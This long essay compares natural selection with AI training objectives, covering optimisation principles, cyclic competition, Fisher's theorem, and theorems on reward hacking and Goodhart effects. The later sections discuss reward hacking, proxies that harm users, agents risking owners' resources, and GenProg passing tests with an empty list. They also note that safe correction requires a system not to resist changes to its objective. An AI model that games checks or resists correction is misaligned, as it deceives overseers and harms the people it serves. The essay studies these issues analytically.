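One of their examples has such a function. Birds need nest sites to breed, and the example assumes asexual reproduction to keep the algebra simple. Suppose a wood has 100 sites. Each spring the birds that survived the winter get sites at random, and those without one leave for good. Each breeding bird raises 3 young, and half of all the birds, old and young, survive the next winter. The population settles at 200, because 100 breeders and their 300 young make 400 birds, of which 200 survive. Each survivor then has a 50 per cent chance of getting a site.

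Now a mutant appears that is better at finding food and raises 4 young. The table shows how many birds each type leaves, on average, for each bird of that type alive the previous spring.

| Residents | Birds in spring | Chance of a site | Original type | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | 200 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Mutant | 250 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The original birds need a 50 per cent chance of a site to replace themselves, and the mutants need only 40 per cent. The mutants multiply until the chance falls to 40 per cent, which is too low for the original birds, so they die out. A later mutant that raised 5 young would need only 33 per cent and would replace the first mutants.

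Selection here maximises the number of young a breeding bird can raise, which we can compare between any two birds without knowing their rivals. It also makes the wood as hard to live in as it can be while still supporting birds. Metz and colleagues prove that whenever selection maximises a function of the traits, it also minimises some measure of the quality of the environment, and vice versa. They call this a *Verelendung* principle, from the German for impoverishment. Biologists already knew the special case in which types compete for one limiting resource and the winner is the type that can persist on the least of it.

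### The condition for an optimisation principle

Metz and colleagues' theorem covers every environment that residents can create. An optimisation principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)].

"Sign" means only whether a quantity is positive, negative or zero. ψ measures how well a type copes, and φ how good the environment is. For the birds, φ(E) can be the chance of getting a site, and ψ(X) can be the negative of the chance that type X needs to break even. For a mutant among the original birds, the sum is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the mutant type spreads. For an original bird among mutants, it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the original type dies out.

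If the equation holds, a type with a higher ψ can always invade one with a lower ψ, so selection maximises ψ. Conversely, suppose selection maximises ψ whichever types are available. This includes the case where there are only two types, X and Y, so X can invade Y exactly when ψ(X) is greater than ψ(Y). If we define φ(E(Y)) as −ψ(Y), the equation follows.

Even when an optimisation principle exists, it may not be one of the usual measures of fitness. Metz and colleagues consider an animal that can start breeding early or late. An animal that matures at age T has T − 1 young a year, so waiting makes it more fertile, but it may die before it matures. Suppose that in an empty habitat young animals die at a rate of 0.25 a year and adults at a rate of 0.5. If crowding reduces the number of births, selection maximises the expected number of young in a lifetime, and the winning type matures at age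 5. If crowding kills young animals instead, selection maximises ln[(T − 1)/0.5]/T, and the winning type matures at about age 3.2. What selection maximises therefore depends on how crowding affects the animals, even when their biology is the same.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann conclude in the later journal version, *When does evolution optimize?* (2008), that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is very simple.

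### Winners in a circle

Some strains of the bacterium *E. coli* make toxins called colicins. According to the review *Spatial structure*, toxic bacteria kill sensitive ones, resistant bacteria outcompete toxic ones, and sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, because resistance has a cost. If an optimisation principle existed, it would have to satisfy

ψ(toxic) > ψ(sensitive) > ψ(resistant) > ψ(toxic).

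No number is greater than itself, so there is no such function, however complicated we make it.

This argument assumes that each type can invade while it is rare, which depends on where the bacteria live. On a surface, a few toxic cells can kill the sensitive cells around them and take over the space. In a well-mixed liquid, other bacteria share the benefit of the killing, but only the toxic cells bear the burden of making the toxin, so they rarely do well when they are rare. That breaks the circle, but there is still no ψ, because rare sensitive cells can't invade a population of toxic ones either. The toxic cells' failure to invade requires ψ(sensitive) to be greater than ψ(toxic), and the sensitive cells' failure requires the opposite.

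Animals can form the same kind of circle. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe three kinds of male side-blotched lizard. Territorial males do best where most males guard their mates, mate-guarding males do best where most are "sneakers", and sneakers do best where most are territorial.

Within a single line of descent, too, each type can be fitter than the one before it and the last can still lose to the first. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, grew yeast for 1,000 generations and then made samples from different times compete. In one population, yeast from generation 335 was 3.8 per cent fitter than the original ancestor, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2 per cent fitter than yeast from generation 335. Yet the yeast from generation 1,000 often lost to the ancestor, although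 adding the two gains suggests that it should have been about 5 per cent fitter.

The ancestor carried a virus that let it make a toxin and made it immune to that toxin. By generation 335 its descendants had stopped making the toxin but were still immune. By generation 1,000 they had lost their immunity as well, which did them no harm because none of their neighbours made the toxin any more. The yeast's own genes had improved in the meantime, and when Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor, the generation-1,000 yeast beat it by 4.3 per cent. So each step was an improvement over the one before, but the yeast had lost a defence that it needed only against its distant ancestor.

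### How often optimisation fails

Dieckmann and Ferrière think optimisation principles are very rare in nature. One can exist if residents affect newcomers through a single number, such as the chance of getting a nest site. But if residents affect, say, food for the young and space for adults separately, a type that copes well with one shortage may cope badly with the other. Dieckmann and Ferrière expect real environments always to involve several such numbers, though some will matter much more than others.

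In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bacterial strain's advantage depends on how common it is. They used a very simple environment, where *E. coli* grow on glucose and researchers move a hundredth of them to fresh food every day. They made pairs of closely related strains compete, with one strain starting at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the population. In about 80 per cent of pairs, the strain's advantage changed with how common it was, usually shrinking as the strain spread.

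This is partly because a faster strain uses up the glucose sooner. In one competition, rapid growth lasted about eight hours when the ancestor was in the majority and about seven when the mutant was. An advantage that builds up steadily during rapid growth would therefore be about an eighth smaller when the mutant is in the majority.

But the theorem depends only on the sign of invasion fitness, not its size. Ascensao and colleagues point out that competition for glucose alone can't turn an advantage into a disadvantage. In at least two pairs the sign did change, so each strain could probably invade the other when rare, and no ψ could rank them. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows that fitness is seldom constant, but it greatly overstates how often these strains lacked a clear winner.

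A fitness ranking can also be useful without being exact. *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* reports that short-term fitness largely, but not entirely, predicted which strains did well in the long term.

Selection can even lead a population to a fitness *minimum*, as Dieckmann and Ferrière describe. Suppose that medium-sized seeds are the most common food in a forest, so selection favours birds with medium-sized beaks. Once nearly all the birds have them, medium-sized seeds become scarce. Each step towards medium-sized beaks was an improvement, yet the typical bird is now worse off than one with a slightly smaller or larger beak. The population may then split in two, and Dieckmann and Ferrière think that new species can form this way.

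### What Fisher's theorem adds

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", published in 1930, may seem to contradict all this, because people often cite it as proof that selection raises average fitness. For types that reproduce asexually, the replicator equation leads to a version of it:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + E(df/dt)

Here f̄ is the average growth rate in the population. The first term on the right is the variance in growth rates between types. It is never negative, and it measures how much the average rises because fitter types are becoming more common. The second term is the average change in the types' own growth rates as their conditions change. (In sexual populations, the first term includes only the part of the variance that parents reliably pass on.)

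If conditions stay fixed, the second term is zero and average fitness can only rise. But no population can keep growing faster and faster, as Fisher knew. Dieckmann and Ferrière quote his explanation that "deterioration", caused by mutations or by changes in the climate, the land or other organisms, offsets the progress made by selection. They add that the evolving population itself causes much of this deterioration. The mutant birds did better than the original ones, but they made nest sites harder to get, and average growth returned to exactly its original rate.

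In a simplified version of the lizards' contest, the two terms always cancel. Each kind of male has a growth rate equal to the share of males it beats minus the share that beat it. If 50 per cent of males are territorial, 30 per cent guard their mates and 20 per cent are sneakers, their growth rates are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2, which average zero when weighted by those shares. The variance is 0.04, so selection raises average fitness at a rate of 0.04, while the change in the mix of rivals lowers it at the same rate. The average therefore stays at zero however long the contest goes on.

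So Fisher's theorem correctly describes one of two effects. We can't use it alone to predict whether average fitness will rise, because that depends on the other effect too. It also doesn't give us a ψ for the lizards, because the first term is positive even while their population cycles through the same states.

### A growing average and a dying population

Selection may maximise something only over many generations. The first difficulty is how to average good and bad years, which arises even when the types don't affect one another.

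*The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober 2001) discusses an example by Lewontin and Cohen. Each year a population has a 90 per cent chance of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance of shrinking to 0.3 of its size. The average factor is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02, so the expected population size grows by 2 per cent a year, even though the population is almost certain to die out.

Growth multiplies from year to year, so the population's long-run size depends on the product of the yearly growth factors. Nine good years and one bad one multiply the population by 1.1⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.71. The tenth root of this product is about 0.966, so in a typical run the population shrinks by about 3.4 per cent a year. This tenth root is the *geometric* mean of the yearly factors, while 1.02 is their ordinary, or arithmetic, mean.

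Imagine a great many such populations, each with 10,000 members.

| Years | Average size | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 72,000 | 310 |
| 300 | 3.8 million | less than 1 |

After 100 years, only about one in five populations have grown, those with seven or fewer bad years. A few of those have become enormous and pull up the average. Each population has only one history, so the typical figure is a much better guide than the average to what will happen to it.

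A steady type that exactly replaced itself every year would almost certainly outlast the risky population, despite its lower arithmetic mean. Invasion fitness is the right measure because it averages the logarithms of the yearly factors. For the risky population, ρ = 0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = −0.035, compared with 0 for the steady type.

Sober also considers luck that affects individuals separately, instead of giving everyone a good or bad year together. He reports the biologist John Gillespie's result that a type's fitness is then roughly its average number of offspring minus the variance divided by N, the size of the whole population. Suppose one type always has 2 offspring, while another averages 2.1 with a variance of 1. In a population of 5, the second type's fitness is about 1.9, which is lower than the first type's 2. In a population of 100, it is about 2.09, which is higher. The ranking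 depends on population size even if the individuals live so far apart that they never affect one another.

### Fitness as a long-run limit

Sober sees no need to choose between short-term and long-term fitness. He compares them to the prospects of two babies. The first has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 20 and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of reaching 60. For the second, those chances are 97 and 90 per cent. The first is therefore more likely to reach 20 and the second more likely to reach 60, without contradiction. On this view, long-term fitness summarises a series of short-term values.

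The biologist J. M. Thoday wanted a long-term measure and proposed the chance of having descendants in about 100 million years. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, object that any such date is arbitrary, since events a year later would count for nothing. They define an individual's fitness by a limit instead:

F = exp[ lim (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) ln φ(ω, t) dω ], as t → ∞

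Each ω is one possible future for the individual's descendants, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t in that future. (This φ is unrelated to the one in Metz and colleagues' theorem.) The formula averages the logarithm of that number over all possible futures, divides by the time elapsed, and finds the value this approaches as time goes on. The exponential converts the result into a growth factor. For Lewontin and Cohen's case it gives 0.966, ignoring the fact that a real population can't fall below one individual.

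This definition solves some old problems. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that doesn't reduce their number of offspring but makes all the offspring sterile. Counting offspring misses the harm, and counting grandchildren would miss a similar mutation that took a dozen generations to act. Pence and Ramsey's formula has no cut-off after a set number of generations, so it can account for both.

However, Pence and Ramsey need assumptions to ensure that the limit exists. One is that the descendants always have some chance of surviving, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The assumptions also rule out chaotic changes in numbers and any effect of crowding on selection. Pence and Ramsey accept that their formula therefore doesn't cover every population, and they refer readers to more general work in Metz and colleagues' field.

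The assumption about crowding removes the feedback that causes circles. If residents don't affect the conditions that newcomers meet, there is only one environment, and F can serve as ψ. The formula ranks types that could already be ranked, and it can't be applied to the lizards.

### Averages over a changing world

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, argue that no single number can forecast long-term success in general. They return to the peppered moths. Suppose a dark moth escapes from birds 90 per cent of the time on dark trees and 10 per cent of the time on light ones. If a nearby factory opens and closes at random and is open half the time, a dark moth's descendants will escape half the time in the long run, whatever colour the trees are today. But if the factory either opens for good or never opens, they will escape either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, so the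 average of 50 per cent would be wrong in both cases.

A longer average might include the factory's eventual closure, but it also gives mutation more time to change the moths' colour. Suppose one moth in 10,000 differs in colour from its parent. Over 100 generations, about 99 per cent of lines of descent will keep their original colour. Over 100,000 generations, almost none will. A light moth and a dark one will then have descendants of both colours in much the same proportions, so their long-run growth rates will be nearly equal. The average will be reliable, but we can no longer use it to tell which colour is better.

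Doulcier and colleagues also mention the feedback between organisms and their environment. In the wood, a bird's descendants will meet different numbers of rivals depending on which mutants have spread by then. So a biologist would have to know how evolution turned out before listing the environments to average over. This seems to me a stronger objection than mutation, because it also applies over short periods.

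### Selection that ends in extinction

Selection doesn't even reliably favour traits that allow a population to survive. Invasion fitness measures how a type does while it is rare, in conditions the residents have created, and those conditions disappear if the type succeeds.

Suppose large animals push small ones away from food but use so much energy growing that they have fewer young. With plenty of room, a population of small animals grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, and a few large animals among them increase by a factor of 1.4. As large animals become more common, all the animals lose more food and energy in fights, until a population made up entirely of large animals has a yearly factor of 0.9 and shrinks. A small animal in that population would have a factor of 0.8. The large animals have the advantage at every stage, so they take over, and then 1,000 of them dwindle to about 5 in 50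 years.

Dieckmann and Ferrière use the term "evolutionary suicide" for cases where mutation and selection carry a population past the point where it can persist. They also describe models with less drastic results. In one, animals evolve ever larger bodies and the population gradually shrinks until chance events could wipe it out. In another, numbers stay high for a long time as body size increases, then suddenly collapse to a much lower level. J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1932 that competition between trees for light could end in extinction.

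Selection can maximise a quantity and still make extinction more likely. Dieckmann and Ferrière give a model in which crowding affects every individual equally, so selection maximises the growth rate r. Next year's population is r × N × e^(−0.001N), where N is this year's. With r = 5, the population settles at about 1,600. With r = 20, it averages about 3,000 but swings violently, because a large generation leaves too little for the next. It can fall to about 100, which makes extinction much more likely.

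These mathematical models show what selection can do, but not how often it happens. Many standard models cannot show this effect at all. Smith and colleagues point out that models based on relative fitness usually fix the population size in advance, so it stays the same however badly the population's members are doing.

Populations that destroy themselves leave room for others, and the species alive today may be partly those that avoided self-destructive traits. But this filter works only after a population has died out, so it doesn't stop the large animals from spreading among the small ones.

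### Fixed and shifting landscapes in training

The wildlife charity's network has the simplest kind of optimisation principle. Its only environment is a fixed set of labelled photographs, so minus the loss can serve as ψ. Gradient descent may stop well above the lowest possible loss, but the loss still provides a definite scale for measuring the shortfall.

Reinforcement learning can have a fixed scale too, even though an agent meets new situations as its behaviour changes. If the tasks and the scoring rule stay the same, and there are no other learners, the agent's average reward depends only on its own weights.

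Self-play may have no such scale, because the opponent changes along with the program. Suppose strategy A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Training could then cycle through the three, with each version beating the one before, and no ψ could rank them all. Engineers who compared each version only with its predecessor would see steady progress, as they would have with the yeast. Testing every version against a fixed set of old opponents would give them a stable scale, but training against the latest opponent might not raise the score on it. Although people write the rules and decide to reward winning, selection in self-play is closer in form to selection among the lizards than to the training of the charity's network.

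## Can a designed objective track what it stands for?

The wildlife charity can rank any two networks by their loss, but the ranking helps only if networks with a lower loss are better at naming animals. An objective that tracks its target *exactly* never rewards a change for the worse. One that tracks its target *well enough* sometimes does, but training is too limited for these mistakes to do much harm. An objective that would eventually lead away from its target can still be useful if people *correct it repeatedly* and in time. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these three cases, mostly for very simple agents.

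### Exact tracking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A pair doesn't count if either reward ranks the two policies equally.

They start with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans. But a score that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning both is worth twice as much. In this house, designers can safely leave rooms out of the score as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room they include.

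The robot has only eight plans to choose from. Agents in reinforcement learning can usually also act at random, with any probabilities, and this makes exact tracking much harder. Suppose a delivery robot moves between a depot and a shop. Taking goods to the shop is worth 3, bringing returns back is worth 2, and waiting at the depot is worth nothing. Waiting at the shop, where the robot can help customers, is worth 1.2, but the designers round this to 1. The robot is equally likely to start in either place, and each step counts half as much as the one before. (The layout and the rounded rewards come from an example by Skalse and colleagues.)

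| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always head for the depot | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stay put | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Always head for the shop | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Go back and forth | 5.0 | 5.0 |

So far the proxy misses one difference but doesn't reverse any ranking. If the robot always returns from the shop to the depot, and leaves the depot only 2 per cent of the time, its policy is worth 1.12 by either measure, because it never waits at the shop. The proxy therefore ranks this policy above staying put, although staying put is actually worth more.

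Skalse and colleagues prove that some reversal like this is unavoidable when an agent can use any policy, including random ones. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the useless case where one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

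The idea behind the proof is that a policy's value is a simple sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often policy π does so, with later occurrences counting for less. We can therefore picture each policy as a point on a flat, tilted board, with its value as the height. Unless the true reward and the proxy tilt the board in exactly the same direction, some small move raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that move. The table has only four policies, so there may be no policy where that move would lead.

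Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps, but considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't, because it still leaves room for small steps. According to Skalse and colleagues' theorem for finite lists, some informative proxy would be safe without ranking every policy as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in the theorem, which fails if the policies' values of F all lie on one straight line. An informative reward can then rank the policies only in one order or the reverse, so an informative proxy must either agree completely with the true reward or be hackable.

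These theorems show that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that it will matter. In the delivery example, the loss from the reversal is 0.08, and the policy with the highest proxy score is still the best one. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if the robot could do more good by solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard "clearly too restrictive" and looks for a definition that separates reasonable proxies from scores unrelated to the target.

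### Tasks that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some tasks cannot be captured by any *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. For these tasks, we can't assume, as we have so far, that a true reward of this kind exists and the designers only have to match it.

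Suppose a security robot may patrol a ring of rooms in either direction but must not turn back. If both directions earn the highest possible reward, then going clockwise and going anticlockwise must both be best actions in every room. A robot that paces between two rooms is then also taking a best action every time, so it earns just as much. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a similar argument about rock, paper, scissors. No Markov reward can make playing each move a third of the time the only best policy, because if the mixture is best, so is always playing rock.

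The designers can easily solve the patrol problem by adding the robot's last direction of movement to its record of its situation and rewarding it for continuing that way. So the obstacle is the information available to the reward, not the use of a number to express the task. But Abel and colleagues warn that rewards based on a long history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly.

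Some of their other examples are less troubling. In one, two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a place it never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and these two policies produce the same outcomes.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, in reasonable computing time. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Designers who don't know where an agent will operate may therefore be unable to write an exact objective, even if they understand the task clearly.

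### When the objective leaves something out

An inexact objective could still be harmless. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when the things people value all compete for the same resources and a robot optimises only some of them.

Suppose a family with £100,000 in savings asks a robot to improve its house. The robot can spend the savings and then borrow. The value to the family is 20√h + s, where h is spending on the house and s is savings, both in thousands of pounds. The first improvements add the most value, and every pound spent on the house reduces savings by a pound.

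| Spent on house (h) | Savings (s) | Value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 175 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 225 | −125 | 175 |
| 400 | −300 | 100 |
| 900 | −800 | −200 |

The robot's score rises with each row of the table, while the family does better at first and then much worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any level we name. One condition is that every extreme change must be impossible or undesirable, which usually holds if each good matters less, or takes more resources to increase, as it becomes plentiful. Another is that something the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

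To see why, choose a level such as 175. The family is at least that well off when the robot has spent between 25 and 225. At 225 the robot can still borrow and spend another pound, which raises its score and takes the family below 175. The same argument works for any other level. But the argument fails if the bank won't lend more than £125,000. The robot then has to stop at 175, and the family is better off than it was at the start, even though the objective is incomplete.

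Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a content recommendation service with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being. These attributes compete for users' attention and screen space. Optimising a proxy made from any two of them eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

### Limiting how far optimisation goes

The family would have done well if the robot had stopped early, and engineers often try for a similar effect with language models. They train a *reward model* on people's judgements and use it to score the language model's answers. Since a reward model always makes some errors, they subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is usually proportional to the *KL divergence*, which is the average of ln(trained model's probability / starting model's probability) over the trained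 model's answers.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that this may not protect the target if extreme errors are too common. They treat the score as the true value plus an error, which is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose the starting model's chance of an error above t points is 1/t² in a heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in a light-tailed one. We train a new model that gives answers with errors above t a larger fraction of the time, 10/t, and is otherwise the same. This raises the average score by about 10 points or more in both cases.

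| Error above | How often the new model makes it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can rely on rarer and larger errors until the penalty almost disappears, while the gain in score remains. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so people are no better off. With a light tail, huge errors were so improbable to begin with that the penalty stays close to 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy rises without limit as engineers relax the penalty.

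Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger one scored unusually highly. A language model that produced the best example 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is good evidence that the heavy-tailed problem didn't affect that reward model, but weak evidence about later ones. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply either.

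The theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies with high scores and small penalties exist, and training might well find better ones. A score with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, can't produce this problem, though a system may still find other ways to hack it.

Engineers can also limit how far ahead an agent plans. This matters when an agent learns in a simulation, because an inaccurate simulation can lead it to choose badly even with the right reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Skalse and colleagues' main theorem to this case. If an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a simulation that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does must reverse the order of at least one pair. The only exception is when all policies are equally good in the simulation or all are equally good in reality.

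But the reversals may be small. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and the simulation misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of what happens next. Then the simulation and reality can't each favour a different policy by more than ε, provided the agent's planning horizon is no longer than

H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon, H, is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. If the simulation misplaces 1 per cent of the probability and we can tolerate a reversal worth one step's full reward, H can be at most 11 steps. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead can earn at most 100 times that reward, and with the same simulation the guarantee allows reversals worth almost 50 times it. Reducing them to one step's reward would require a simulation about 100 times as accurate. These figures are for the worst case, and most errors of that size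 would do less damage.

### Changing the objective in time

The family could change the robot's instructions instead of stopping it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the value of a small increase in it, divided by the shared resources the increase uses. For the house this is 10/√h, and for savings it is always 1. When the robot has spent 25, the house has a sensitivity of 2, so the family should ask for a better house. At 100 the two sensitivities are equal. If the robot spends more than that, the family should ask it to rebuild the savings.

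With more attributes, people should give the robot a proxy made up of those with the highest sensitivities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising this proxy also raises the true value, as long as conditions stay close to what they were when people chose it. People then choose a new proxy. If the robot can also hold everything outside the proxy constant, it can reach the best possible outcome when people repeatedly ask it to trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one.

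The robot has to change the world slowly compared with how often people review its objective, and it must not stop them from changing that objective or waste resources the proxy omits. A robot that might destroy any amount of savings to improve a house by a penny's worth could do unlimited harm before the first review, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

People also need to know how they value everything that matters, including what they left out of the objective. The family can't correct a robot that is running up debts if nobody looks at the bank statements, and dairy breeders couldn't correct their index well without good evidence about fertility. Repeated correction means people don't have to specify a complete objective in advance, but they still have to measure what is missing from it.

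### When the best reward is not the target

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that when an agent has limited time to learn, the best reward can differ from the designer's target, even if the designer can measure that target perfectly.

They define the *optimal reward* for an agent as the reward r that gives the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might meet. Fitness is F(h), where h is the agent's history when it learns from r in a given environment. F is a formula that the researchers wrote, not a measure of reproduction in a population.

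They tested the idea in a simulated 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four areas. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but the corners varied from one environment to the next. An agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and each meal prevented hunger for one step. Drinking gave no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

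Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each based only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Each agent learned by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Agents rewarded only for fitness, with 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. They did better when hunger was also penalized, but many other rewards worked better still.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
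|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards made agents so keen to avoid thirst that they seldom ate.

An agent rewarded only for eating has to discover that walking to the water will let it eat later. With a small penalty for thirst, it learns straight away that drinking helps. Rewarding something other than fitness helps because the agent is limited. Given unlimited time, the learning method would eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward, so fitness alone might then be enough.

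The best reward is nonetheless hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Suppose that over 100 steps, one agent eats once and is never thirsty, so its reward is 0.5 − 99 × 0.01 = −0.49. Another eats twice but is thirsty for 80 of the other 98 steps, so its reward is 1 − 18 × 0.01 − 80 × 0.05 = −3.18. The second agent has twice the fitness but far less reward. A designer who insisted that reward track fitness exactly would therefore have rejected the reward that produced the most fitness.

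Animals also find many things rewarding that don't directly increase their fitness. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues mention monkeys that work for hours on mechanical puzzles and hungry rats that sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating. They argue that evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding because they helped animals reproduce, and that rewards differ only in how directly they relate to reproductive success.

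This weakens one way of using human history as a warning about AI. Human desires may have served short-lived learners better than a desire for fitness would have, so the difference between the two doesn't by itself show that selection worked poorly. But Singh and colleagues chose their reward for a particular range of environments. If thirst stopped preventing agents from eating, the penalty for thirst would still send them to the water, even though drinking no longer helped them eat. Contraception made a similar change for humans by letting them have sex without reproducing.

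### Rewards that follow the environment

If the best reward depends on the environment, it may have to change when the environment does. Testing thousands of rewards each time would be slow. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, instead calculate how an agent's fitness would change if its reward changed slightly, and repeatedly adjust the reward in the direction that raises fitness. Their method uses the agent's experience to adjust the reward while the agent is learning from it, but people still have to supply the measure of fitness.

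Other researchers have let survival determine the reward function. In the simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents that keep up their energy live longer and have more children. Each child inherits its parent's reward function with small random changes, then learns from it throughout its life. Starting from random rewards, populations evolved to find food rewarding, as expected. The reward for movement was less predictable. It sometimes became slightly negative, which discourages wasted effort, and sometimes strongly positive, which can make agents too active to forage efficiently. So selecting rewards by survival doesn't guarantee sensible ones.

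Inheritance with random changes can adjust rewards only from one generation to the next. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) also lets agents use what they learn to adjust their rewards during their lives. The simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, grow, and reproduce in pairs. An Ent inherits from its mother a set of numbers that determine how rewarding various things are, and an expectation of how much reward each should bring over time. It revises both based on its experience and passes the revised versions on to its young.

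Bailey gave the population challenges that threatened its survival. The Ents gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run, did more of what helped them, and responded appropriately to new objects. Nobody changed their rewards for them or told them to survive. An agent with a fixed reward can learn new ways to get what it already finds rewarding, whereas the Ents also changed what they found rewarding. Bailey doesn't claim such a process will find the best rewards, and points out that real organisms often get stuck with poor inherited solutions.

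The Ents' rewards came to track what kept the population going, which may not be what a designer wants. Haasdijk's robots had a written score that never changed, and they kept collecting pucks even though this shortened their lives. If they had been able to revise their rewards as the Ents do, they might have learned to avoid the pucks and lived longer, but they would have been useless to a designer who wanted pucks collected.

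The need to survive can also give an agent reasons to take risks at its owner's expense. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that stop operating when their resources run out. Suppose an agent has 10 credits and can take a gamble with an equal chance of gaining 20 or losing 50. It can't lose more than the 10 it has, so on average it gains 5. If its owner has to pay the rest of the debt, the owner loses 15 on average. Similarly, an AI assistant may ignore what happens after a user leaves, although the user still has to live with the consequences of its last answer.

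## Can an environment be gamed?

GenProg is a genetic algorithm that repairs faulty software, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes left numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

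The researchers wanted sorted numbers, so the empty list was a cheat. It is harder to say what a plant or an animal would have to do to cheat natural selection.

### Whether hacking needs an outside target

One argument is that an environment can't be gamed, because reward hacking defeats the purpose of a score, and an environment has no such purpose. If a cuckoo leaves its eggs in another bird's nest and the chicks survive and breed, it has succeeded as fully as a bird that raises its own, even if it may seem to have cheated. This is because leaving descendants isn't a proxy for some further achievement.

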